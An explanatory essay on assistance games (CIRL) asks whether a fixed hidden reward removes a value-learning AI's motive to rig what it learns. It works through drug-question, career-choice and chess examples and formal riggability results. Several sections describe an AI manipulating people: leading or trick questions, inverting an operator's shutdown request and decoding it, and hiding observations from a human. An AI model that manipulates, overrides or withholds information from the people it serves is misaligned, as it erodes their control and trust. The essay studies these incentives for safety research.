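# Whether a fixed true reward stops a value-learning AI from steering what it learns

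## Assistance games: learning a reward that only the human knows

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who act in the same surroundings and work towards the same goal, which only the person knows. The standard version comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), and many researchers still call the game CIRL after that title. In this model the person's goal is fixed before the assistant acts, and the person's behaviour is evidence about it. Some researchers conclude that the assistant gains nothing by tampering with the evidence, because it cannot change the goal. How far that holds depends on assumptions that are easy to confuse with one another, and separating them requires an exact account of the game.

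### Why learn a reward at all

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for better results. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training software by trial and error, the designer usually writes this rule and the software searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. It is hard to write a rule that rewards only what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot collects the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, indefinitely.

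Designers can and do patch such a rule. As Armstrong, Leike and colleagues describe in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), designers usually start with a simple proxy, watch the agent find an easy way to score well on it, add a requirement and try again. This works as long as somebody notices the failure and can still correct the machine. Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of CIRL, doubts that correction will remain possible. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will take steps to stop people from interfering with it. He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour.

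Inverse reinforcement learning, which predates the assistance game, infers from a record of someone's behaviour which reward function would make that behaviour sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in using it directly. First, a robot that watches people in the morning and adopts their reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself instead of for them. Second, watching an expert is a poor way to learn. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare beans are, or what to do about a pot left on the heat. The assistance game addresses both flaws by making the human's reward the robot's payoff and letting the human choose actions in order to teach.

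### The rules of the game

The 2016 definition has these parts:

- a set of world states, and a rule for how likely each next state is, given the present state and what both players do;
- one set of actions for the human and another for the assistant (a "robot" in the original);
- a set of possible reward parameters, written θ, each of which stands for one thing the human might want;
- a single reward function R(s, h, a; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action h, the assistant's action a, and θ;
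- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with one random draw that sets both the starting state and θ. The human sees θ, but the assistant knows only the distribution it was drawn from. At each step, both players observe the state, act, and see each other's action. The state then changes, while θ stays the same. Both players receive the same reward R, so their interests don't conflict, and an assistant that plays optimally can fail the human only through ignorance.

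The assistant can't work out θ from its score after each step, because its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, takes in only the history of states and actions, which doesn't include rewards. The total reward measures how well the human and the assistant did together, but the assistant never observes it. Other versions of the game do let the assistant see rewards. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated play in which the assistant sees the reward it has just earned and the human's preference may differ from round to round. Nature still fixes the whole sequence of preferences before the first round. The paper proves that if later preferences may depend on earlier play, there are fundamental limits to what the players can learn.

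The missing signal also separates assistance games from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, in which the system learns to produce answers that human raters approve of. Raters make mistakes, so a system rewarded for their approval can earn more reward by misleading them. In an assistance game, performance depends on the hidden θ, regardless of what the human says about it, which Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) count as a main advantage in *AssistanceZero*.

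### From behaviour to beliefs

Statisticians call a quantity like θ a hidden variable: it has a definite value, nobody on the assistant's side can observe it directly, and it affects things that they can observe. The assistant begins with a prior, which is a probability for each possible θ before any evidence comes in. Once the human has acted, it replaces the prior with a posterior, the probabilities revised in the light of that action. To get from one to the other it needs a human model, an assumption about how likely each human action is, given θ and the situation. Bayes' rule combines them:

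posterior of θ ∝ prior of θ × probability of the observed action, given θ and the situation

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; the assistant rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot's prior treats every θ as equally likely, and it models people as making two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees the human make two staples, its posterior is spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, and the best it can do is act as though θ were exactly 1/6. The expected worth is then 75 for 90 staples, 50 for 50 of each, and 15 for 90 paperclips.

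The robot can learn this from the staples only because of its model of the human. If it had assumed that people make whatever is nearest to hand, the same two staples would not have changed its prior.

A common human model makes people noisily rational: they choose better actions more often, in proportion to the exponential of β times the action's value. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) explain in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the modelled person acts at random when β is near zero and settles on only the best actions as β grows. The simplest version assumes people act as if no assistant were there, but a sensible person in an assistance game considers how the assistant will respond. Take someone with θ = 0.49 in the office-supplies game. Alone, this person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make ninety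 more, worth 45.9, whereas one of each would lead it to make fifty of each, worth 50. Sending the clearer message is therefore worth giving up 0.02. An assistant that overlooks such messages can be very hard to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a block-building robot that assumes the person is working alone and starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape. In one such case, it builds that shape whatever block the person places, while a robot that expects signals gets the right shape from one block.

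Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's posterior over θ, so the assistant needs no other record of the past. Anything that changes the posterior can therefore change what the assistant does next. This is why it matters whether the assistant might have an incentive to change the posterior itself.

Until recently, researchers had solved these games only in very small settings. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft. Their task had more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier studies had fewer than 20. They built their human model from 18 recorded sessions with five people, combining imitation of those people with planning towards the goal. Real players needed fewer actions to finish a house with the assistant's help, and rated its helpfulness at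 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. Such results are still rare. Lawrence Chan, who worked on a variant of CIRL as a student, writes in *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* that the approach was never widely adopted, mostly because it was too hard to apply to large models. The industry settled on cruder reward learning, with no human acting alongside the AI. The safety argument is therefore mainly about what such a design could guarantee, and much less about the chatbots people use.

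### A person who may or may not want a drug

A small example can test that argument. Its figures are adapted from researcher Jessica Taylor's 2016 comment on Stuart Armstrong's forum post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. In Taylor's version, the drug is heroin and the person speaks after the AI has given or withheld it, whereas the assistant here may ask first.

The person wants the drug with probability 0.4. Giving it is worth +5 if the person wants it and −5 if not, and withholding it is worth 0 either way. If the assistant doesn't ask, giving the drug has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the assistant should withhold it.

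If the AI asks a neutral question, the person answers correctly 80% of the time. A yes can come from someone who wants the drug and says so (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32) or from someone who doesn't want it and answers wrongly (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). The probability of a yes is therefore 0.44, and the posterior probability that the person wants the drug after a yes is 0.32 / 0.44, or 0.727. After a no, it is 0.08 / 0.56, or 0.143.

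| Answer | Probability of this answer | Probability that the person wants the drug | Expected worth of giving it | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.44 | 0.727 | +2.27 | give |
| No | 0.56 | 0.143 | −3.57 | withhold (worth 0) |

Asking first is therefore worth 0.44 × 2.27 + 0.56 × 0 = 1.0, compared with 0 for withholding the drug unasked and −1 for giving it unasked. A perfectly reliable answer would be worth 2. At an accuracy of 60%, the question would be worth nothing, because a yes would raise the probability only to 0.5, where giving and withholding the drug have equal expected value. It would also do no harm, provided that asking doesn't itself reduce the reward. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites a classic theorem that the value of information is never negative for a single decision maker, who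 can always ignore the answer.

Suppose the assistant can also ask a leading question, to which the person always says yes, whether or not they want the drug. The answer gives no information about what the person wants, but the question might look attractive for another reason. The assistant can collect a reward of 5 if the person wants the drug and at most 0 if they don't, and a yes points towards the first case. Would the assistant ever prefer the leading question to the neutral one in order to move its estimate towards the reward that is easier to satisfy?

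### Steering the learning and influencing the human

An assistant that chose the leading question for that reason would be steering the learning, which means choosing an action because it is expected to move the learned reward towards one that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong (2015) called this problem "motivated value selection", and later work by Armstrong and colleagues illustrates it with a child who cannot decide between banking and medicine. Banking is the easier career to do well in, and the child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. If the mother is certain to say banking and the father medicine, the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask. The defence of CIRL is that θ, unlike the child's ambition, does not depend on who is asked.

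Influencing the human is a wider notion that covers any change to what a person sees, believes, wants or does, for whatever reason. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender system that makes its users more predictable because they are then easier to keep engaged. Such a system need not be uncertain about its own reward, so it may have no reward learning to steer. Influence can also be harmless. If the assistant tells the person about a side effect before asking the neutral question, it changes the person's beliefs and perhaps the answer, but a good doctor would do the same. Carroll and colleagues reserve the word manipulation for narrower cases, which they describe in terms of whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts on that incentive as part of a plan, whether people are unaware of it,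 and whether it harms them.

An assistant with no reason to steer the human can still have reasons to influence them. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant that fully shares the human's goal must sometimes withhold information from the human to play optimally. An observer cannot always tell steering from other influence by watching the assistant's behavior, since it might ask the leading question only because it is shorter. To tell whether it is steering, the observer has to examine how it scores the leading question against the neutral one, particularly how it expects a yes to change its estimate of θ.

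## Why a reward fixed in advance removes the motive to bias learning

An assistant in an assistance game scores each question by the reward it expects the person to end up with, and that reward depends on the person's actual θ. If the person doesn't want the drug, giving it is worth −5, however confident the assistant has become that they do. A belief can affect the reward only through what the assistant does next, and acting on a false belief usually lowers the reward. The assistant therefore gains nothing by arranging to believe in a θ that is easier to satisfy. Similarly, a doctor may hope that a scan shows a benign result, but a scanner that shows "benign" for every patient wouldn't help the doctor or the patients.

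Removing the motive to bias learning depends on the assistant having the same goal throughout. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give their robot a fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, and learning only makes the robot better at pursuing it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considered agents that acquire new values over time. Following its current values can conflict with learning later ones, which gives such an agent a motive to interfere with the learning. In an assistance game, the person's answer changes the assistant's information about θ but not its goal.

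The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the argument in general terms in a 2020 comment on the forum post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*. An assistance game has a true reward by construction, so an optimal assistant must act like a consistent Bayesian learner about that reward. Such a learner can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. A policy that rigs the learning would need that expectation, so it can't be optimal.

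### The expected posterior equals the prior

The claim about Bayesian learners has a short proof. Let h stand for a complete history of the game, meaning every state and every action by either player, and let R(h; θ) be the total reward that this history brings to a person with parameter θ. The value of a policy π is then

value of π = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_h P(h | θ, π) R(h; θ)

The assistant can affect how likely each history is, but P(θ) is the prior, and π doesn't appear in it. Bayes' rule turns the same quantity into a sum over histories:

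value of π = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_θ P(θ | h) R(h; θ)

In this form there seems to be an opening for the assistant. Each history now counts according to what the assistant believes at the end of it, P(θ | h), so a history that ends in a convenient belief looks attractive. But the assistant can't make convenient beliefs more likely on average. For any θ and any policy,

Σ_h P(h | π) P(θ | h) = Σ_h P(θ, h | π) = P(θ | π) = P(θ)

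The left-hand side is the posterior the assistant expects to hold when the game ends. Multiplying the probability of a history by the probability of θ given that history gives their joint probability, and summing over all histories gives the probability of θ alone. That probability is the prior under every policy, because the game draws θ before the assistant acts. The same steps work from any point during the game, with the assistant's current posterior in place of the prior.

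Many writers call this property conservation of expected evidence. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Paul Christiano, replying to Stuart Armstrong in 2016, used the property as the test of whether a learning process is unbiased.

The assistant's beliefs still move, on average towards the truth. After the neutral question about the drug, its average posterior is 0.61 if the person wants it (0.8 × 0.727 + 0.2 × 0.143) and 0.26 if they don't (0.2 × 0.727 + 0.8 × 0.143). The assistant doesn't know whether the person wants the drug, so it weights these figures by 0.4 and 0.6, which gives its prior of 0.4 again.

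### Several ways to ask about the drug

For the neutral question, the average of the posteriors, weighted by the probability of each answer, also equals the prior: 0.44 × 0.727 + 0.56 × 0.143 = 0.4.

An assistant with a correct model of the person knows that the leading question always gets a yes, so by Bayes' rule the answer leaves the posterior at the prior, (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4. The assistant's best action is still to withhold the drug, so the leading question is worth 0, while the neutral one is worth 1.0. An assistant that shares the person's reward and understands the leading question will therefore never prefer it, even though it always gets the answer that points towards the larger reward.

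Most ways of slanting a question are less extreme. Suppose the assistant could also ask a half-leading question or a discouraging one. Everyone who wants the drug says yes to the half-leading question, and so do half of those who don't want it. Everyone who doesn't want the drug says no to the discouraging question, and so do 20% of those who do want it.

| Question | Probability of a yes | Posterior after a yes | Posterior after a no | Expected posterior | Worth |
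|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 1.00 | 0.400 | – | 0.4 | 0 |
| Half-leading | 0.70 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 0.44 | 0.727 | 0.143 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Discouraging | 0.32 | 1.000 | 0.118 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

A question that brings more yeses makes each yes weaker evidence, so the average of the assistant's possible posteriors is 0.4 whichever question it asks. If the assistant believes with probability p that the person wants the drug, giving it has an expected reward of 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5, and withholding it has a reward of 0. The assistant chooses the better option, so its expected reward is 0 until p reaches 0.5 and rises steadily after that. It can therefore gain only by asking a question informative enough that some answers raise p above 0.5. In this example, the discouraging question gives the highest expected reward, although it brings the fewest yeses.

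### The same argument as a causal diagram

Researchers can look for such a motive without any numbers by drawing a causal influence diagram. Each variable is a node, drawn as a square if it is one of the agent's decisions, a diamond if it is a reward the agent tries to maximise, and a circle otherwise. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and every other arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

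Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that, in problems with a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, leads from the decision through that variable to a reward. In one of their examples, a recommender system chooses posts for a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so a system that maximises clicks may have an incentive to change those opinions. If no directed path leads from the decision to a variable, that variable has the same probabilities under every policy. The last step of the proof above applies this fact to θ.

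In the diagram of an assistance game, arrows run from θ to the human's actions and to the rewards. No directed path leads from the assistant's actions to θ, so the assistant can't change θ as a means to anything. *MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to a training method meant to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in ways its designers didn't intend. By this criterion, an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while an agent trained by the new method has an incentive to control only the immediate results of its present action.

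The person's answer is harder to deal with than θ because the assistant's question does affect it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) covers this case with a further rule. If every path from a variable to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. The rule applies to the person's answer as long as the answer affects the reward only through the assistant's decision to give or withhold the drug.

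They apply the rule to agents that learn the intended reward directly, and they count CIRL among these. They assume that the information the user provides does not itself change the state of the world, that the reward does not depend on this information, and that it does not help the agent predict anything about the world except the intended reward. A real answer may well break one of these assumptions. For instance, if saying yes commits the person to paying for the drug, the answer affects the person's situation whatever the assistant does next, and the assistant may have a reason to prefer one answer.

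Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one. A path from a decision through a variable to a reward means that an incentive is possible, but the agent may still have none, depending on the actual probabilities.

### Learning rules that an agent can rig

For a steering motive to exist, something in this set-up has to change. Armstrong and colleagues work out what by starting from a more general kind of agent. Theirs has a learning process, written ρ, which is any rule that takes a complete history and gives a probability to each possible reward function. They score a policy by the reward function that the agent ends up with:

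value of π = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

This has the same form as the assistance game's sum over histories. In the assistance game, however, P(θ | h) had to be a posterior calculated from the same model that gives the probabilities of the histories. Here ρ can be any rule, including "adopt whatever reward function someone has written on the ground".

They then define two properties a designer might want ρ to have. Both depend on the agent's prior over environments. An environment, μ, is a full description of how the world responds to the agent.

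- A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Formally, there must be a distribution η such that P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h) for every reward function and every complete history.
- A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function, Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R, is the same for every policy, and stays independent of the policy from any point in the game onwards. Otherwise it is riggable.

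An assistance game is uninfluenceable if θ counts as one of the facts about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the proof is the same as the one for θ, with μ in its place. (Readers who compare papers should know that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" for something closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable.)

Armstrong's informal introduction to the paper, *Learning and manipulating learning*, uses a coin to show the difference between learning and rigging. Somebody has tossed the coin, and the agent's reward function depends on which side is up. Before the agent looks, the two reward functions are equally likely. Looking will make it certain which one it has, but averaged over both outcomes, the probabilities are still 50-50. But an agent that can turn the coin over can choose its reward function.

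A learning rule can seem careful and still be riggable. The same post imagines an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The careful rule is to work out which guard is truthful and accept that guard's answer only when certain. But an AI that finds death easier to supply, and suspects that the truthful guard will say cake, can rig this rule by putting off certainty indefinitely. Asking a guard at random and believing the answer is unriggable, even though it gives the wrong result half the time.

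### One child and three priors

Armstrong and colleagues' example of a child choosing between banking and medicine shows how much depends on the prior. The child can ask only one parent. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child who has adopted the banker reward, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child who has adopted the doctor reward. In every version of the example, the parent's answer settles the career, and the versions differ only in what the child believes about the parents.

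Suppose first that the child knows the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one. There is then a fact to discover, which the child can learn from either parent. The process is uninfluenceable, and the parents' shared opinion corresponds to θ.

If the mother is certain to say banking and the father medicine, the process is riggable, because the choice of parent moves the probability of the banker reward from 0 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career the child adopts. Asking her is now worse by the standards of both careers, but the child still does it, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. They prove that for any riggable process, there is some relabelling of its reward functions under which the best policy certainly does worse than another policy by every reward function the agent might learn.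 This never happens with an unriggable process.

If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent will say banking with probability 1/2. The child can't shift the odds by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable, but it isn't uninfluenceable. In the world where the mother would say banking and the father medicine, a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. No single fact about the right career in that world could match both conclusions, so the child's choice of parent decides the career there.

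### What the agents did in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues turned the child's problem into a gridworld, a simulated four-by-three board. The agent starts with money one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money adds 10 under the banker reward, reaching the stethoscope adds 1 under the doctor reward, and each step subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits determines its career. An agent that visits neither treats the two careers as equally likely.

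They trained these agents by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, with 1,000 runs for each set-up. For comparison, they trained a second group for which the right career was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. No action could alter this counterfactual answer. They also used it as the true reward when judging the first group.

| The agent's beliefs about the parents | What the standard agent learned to do | Its own score | Its true reward | Comparison agent |
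|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain: mother says banker, father says doctor | ask the mother, then fetch the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Certain: both say doctor | ask nobody and fetch the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

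When the mother was sure to say "banker", the standard agent still walked over to ask her before going back for the money. It could already predict her answer, but its rule gave full weight to the banker reward only after she had spoken. The unnecessary detour reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. An agent that satisfied the equation for the expected posterior wouldn't have needed to ask, because if it is certain which belief it will hold after asking, it must already hold that belief.

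When both parents were sure to say doctor, the standard agent avoided asking them. Until it asked, it could count half of the banker reward, and 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 was far more than a doctor could earn. Its true reward was −0.1, because it lost 0.1 for taking one step and collected something of no value to a doctor. This is the most worrying of the four results, because the agent did badly by not asking a question whose answer it could predict with certainty. The result also doesn't depend on which parent's answer counts as true, since they agreed.

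The result for four equally likely combinations does depend on treating the mother's answer as the true standard. The agent asked the father because he was nearer, and by its own reckoning it earned an average of (9.7 + 0.7) / 2 = 5.2. Half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the agent then earned −0.3 by her standard, which lowers the true average to 2.45. But the agent's rule gave the mother no more authority than the father. If the designers had been indifferent between the parents, asking the nearer one would have been sensible. The loss occurs because the rule lets the agent choose which parent to ask even though the designers care which one it asks.

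These simulations are very small, with 36 possible combinations of belief and location, and Armstrong and colleagues chose the learning rule to produce the failures. The results show that the definitions correspond to real differences in behaviour, but not how often anyone would build an agent with such a rule.

### Why conserving expected belief is not enough

An agent can satisfy the equation for the expected posterior and still steer what it learns, as a chess example by Armstrong and colleagues shows. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two rewards but not the sides.

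The probability of ending up with the reward for a white win is 1/2 with or without the switch, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still press the switch, because it will then play one side and earn its reward if the other side wins, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

The switch doesn't change the average, but it changes which reward goes with which circumstances. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets the reward for a white win, unless it uses the switch, which changes this to the reward for a black win. A fixed θ rules this out, because in any state of the world θ stays the same whatever the assistant does. The assistant's expected posterior must therefore equal its prior, both overall and within every set of circumstances it can't affect, such as all the cases in which the coin lands heads. The chess agent satisfies only the overall condition.

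Armstrong gave a more disturbing version in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* in 2016. An agent that learns its values from people's answers could build a robot that rewires people to answer at random. It could also build one that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, neither robot changes what the agent expects to learn on average.

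An assistant that correctly models the person and pursues a fixed θ gains nothing from using either robot. In the drug example, if it made the person answer at random, the question would be worth 0 instead of 1.0. If it reversed the answer, it would know this and read a yes as a no, so the question would still be worth 1.0. The person is protected because the assistant is trying to satisfy the θ they had all along and treats their words only as evidence of what that θ is.

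Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial result in the other direction. If the agent considers a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, and hence the same optimal behaviour. The matching uninfluenceable process can be very strange. For the child with four equally likely combinations, in the world where both parents would say banker, its reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The theorem redescribes an unriggable agent but does not change its behaviour, so the chess player still presses the switch.

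### The premises of the argument

Shah and Armstrong disagreed less by the end of their 2020 exchange. In the comments on Armstrong's reply, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Shah explained that the claim was only that an optimal policy for an assistance game won't rig the learning relative to the game's own prior, not that writing down such a game makes an AI safe. Armstrong accepted that there is no rigging if the prior and the updates concern things beyond the AI's influence, but added that a process can look like this and still be riggable. For example, an AI might start at 50-50 between two rewards and "update" on whatever its programmer says, even though it can influence what the programmer says.

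The argument needs four premises, which can fail separately:

- θ is settled before the assistant's first action, and nothing the assistant does can change it. This is what allows the proof to replace P(θ | π) with P(θ).
- The assistant uses one model both to predict what the person will do and to infer θ from it. Without this, P(h | π) and P(θ | h) may not belong to the same joint distribution, and their products need not add up to the prior.
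- That model is right. A wrong model can still satisfy the equation, but the equation then describes only what the assistant expects to believe. An assistant that mistakes the leading question for the neutral one doesn't expect to be misled, and is misled anyway.
- What the assistant observes is evidence of θ and doesn't define it. The child's rule breaks this premise, because the parent's answer makes a career the right one.

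## Reasons to influence the human that remain when learning is unbiased

If all four premises hold, the assistant has no reason to prefer one conclusion about θ to another, but it still uses expected reward to decide what to ask the person, what to show them and what to leave out. The proof covers only what the assistant expects to believe about θ. The person's words and actions can affect the reward in other ways, so the best decision may still be one that influences the person.

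### Three motives in the drug example

An assistant may influence people so that it learns more from their behaviour. Suppose it can ask a trick question so confusing that 90% of people answer the opposite of what they mean. If the assistant knows this, it gives the drug after a "no" and withholds it after a "yes", which has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. The neutral question is worth 1.0, so the assistant prefers the trick question even though most answers to it are false. The assistant's expected posterior is still 0.4, as it is for every other question.

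The assistant may also want to change what the person does, whether or not it learns anything. Suppose the drug is on the bedside table and the person decides whether to take it, with the same 20% chance of a mistake as before. If the assistant does nothing, the person's choice is worth 1.0 on average. A warning that stops everyone who doesn't want the drug and affects no one else raises this to 0.4 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.6. The gain would be the same if the assistant left the room straight after the warning, because the gain comes from the person's own choice.

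The assistant may also know something the person doesn't. Suppose there are two bottles on the table, and the assistant has seen that one is contaminated but cannot speak. It can put that bottle in a drawer. The person then sees less of what is in the room but makes a better choice.

A fixed θ doesn't discourage any of these actions. An assistant can also influence someone without having any of these motives. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) separates an agent's incentive to control something because control brings it more reward from its incentive to affect that thing at all, which includes side effects. For example, if a method that confuses the person is slightly quicker, and the assistant can still work out what they want, it has no reason to use the slower one.

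### A manipulation that the assistant can decode

Carey and Everitt (2023) construct such a case in *Human Control*. An operator is equally likely to want an AI assistant to shut down, do task 1, or do task 2. Before the operator reports which, the assistant decides whether to manipulate them. If left alone, the operator reports accurately. A manipulated operator who wants a shutdown asks for task 1, one who wants task 1 asks for task 2, and one who wants task 2 asks for a shutdown. The assistant hears the report and then shuts down or does one of the tasks.

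Carey writes the payoff, which the operator and the assistant share, as

R = s(2[d₂ = l] + d₁ − 1)

Here s is 0 if the assistant shuts down and 1 otherwise, [d₂ = l] is 1 if the assistant does what the operator wants and 0 otherwise, and d₁ is 1 if the assistant has manipulated the operator and 0 otherwise. A shutdown is therefore worth 0, the right task 1 and a wrong task −1, and manipulation adds 1 whenever the assistant keeps working.

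If the assistant obeys without manipulating, it earns 0, 1 and 1 from the three kinds of operator, an average of 2/3. If it manipulates and then corrects for the shift, it still does what each operator wants but earns 0, 2 and 2, an average of 4/3. In that case, the operator who wanted task 2 has asked for a shutdown, and the assistant ignores the request, which is correct by the operator's own standard. The shifted report contains as much information as the honest one, so the whole gain comes from the bonus. Since the operator values the bonus too, it could stand for something harmless, such as the time saved by a brisk, confusing conversation.

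Now suppose the manipulation has no effect on the operator. The operator reports accurately, but the assistant reverses a shift that never happened. An operator who wants a shutdown gets task 2, one who wants task 1 gets a shutdown, and one who wants task 2 gets task 1. Carey and Everitt put the expected payoff at −2/3, which is worse than shutting down at the start.

That figure leaves out the bonus. Without it the three payoffs are −1, 0 and −1, which do average −2/3, but with the bonus in the formula they are all 0. The bonus can't simply be dropped, because manipulation would then only tie with obedience when the assistant's model is right, and the assistant would have no reason to choose it. A smaller bonus repairs the example:

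| What the assistant does | Average payoff if the report shifts as expected | Average payoff if it doesn't shift |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulates and decodes, bonus of 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Manipulates and decodes, bonus of 0.1 | 0.73 | −0.60 |
| Manipulates and decodes, no bonus | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Doesn't manipulate, and obeys | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With a bonus of 0.1, the assistant does best by manipulating if it is more than 95% sure that the report will shift. Manipulating can do harm even when that confidence is justified. If the assistant is 96% sure, and 96% of operators respond as it expects, the other 4% get an average of −0.6, when obedience would have given them 0.67. The trick question about the drug carries a similar risk. If people understood it and answered it as accurately as the neutral question, giving the drug after they say no would be worth 0.08 × 5 − 0.48 × 5 = −2.0.

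Obedience works equally well with both operators because it doesn't depend on how people respond to manipulation. When the assistant manipulates the operator, it replaces a report that anyone could understand with one that can be understood only by using the assistant's own model. It does this whenever the gain outweighs the chance of being wrong.

### Satisfying people's wishes while overriding their words

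Carey and Everitt use the example of a chatbot to describe what the person loses even when the decoding works. The chatbot's user may or may not want the conversation to end, and the chatbot can influence whether they ask to end it. It could leave the user alone and obey, or it could manipulate the user into asking for the opposite of what they want and then do the opposite of what they ask. Under both policies, the chatbot shuts down whenever the user would want it to, a property that Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment.

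They define a stricter property, shutdown instructability, which only the obedient policy has. The system must shut down whenever the person tells it to. The person must be vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever, given what they can see, continuing is worse for them than stopping. Shutdown must also not leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline, since a system could otherwise avoid being switched off by making itself indispensable. A system that meets all these conditions has an expected value of at least zero for the person.

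The two policies would differ if the user's wishes had been other than the chatbot supposed. For a user who simply wants the chatbot to do as they say, manipulating and inverting is worth −1, and a shutdown is worth 0. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a guarantee that the system never does worse for the person than a shutdown would. The guarantee covers any change in the person's values and behaviour that doesn't make them less vigilant. An assistant that is only shutdown aligned can lack this guarantee, because it relies on having understood the person.

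An assistant in an assistance game would avoid inverting this user's instructions if its prior gave enough weight to people who want obedience for its own sake. The fixed θ makes the assistant serve whatever the person values, but someone still has to include the wish to be obeyed among the values the assistant considers possible.

### Hiding information from a person for their own benefit

In the standard assistance game, both players see the whole state of the world, so the assistant can't hide anything about it from the human. Emmons and colleagues study a version in which each player sees only part of the state. They call an assistant's action observation-interfering if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could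 produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding randomness, without looking at the world again. Deleting lines from a list is interference by this definition, because anyone with the full list could delete the same lines.

Often the assistant has no reason to hide information from the human. In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human should skip it, which is worth 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the expected value rises to 0.5. An optimal assistant therefore exposes its own failures, whereas a system rewarded for human approval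 may gain by hiding them.

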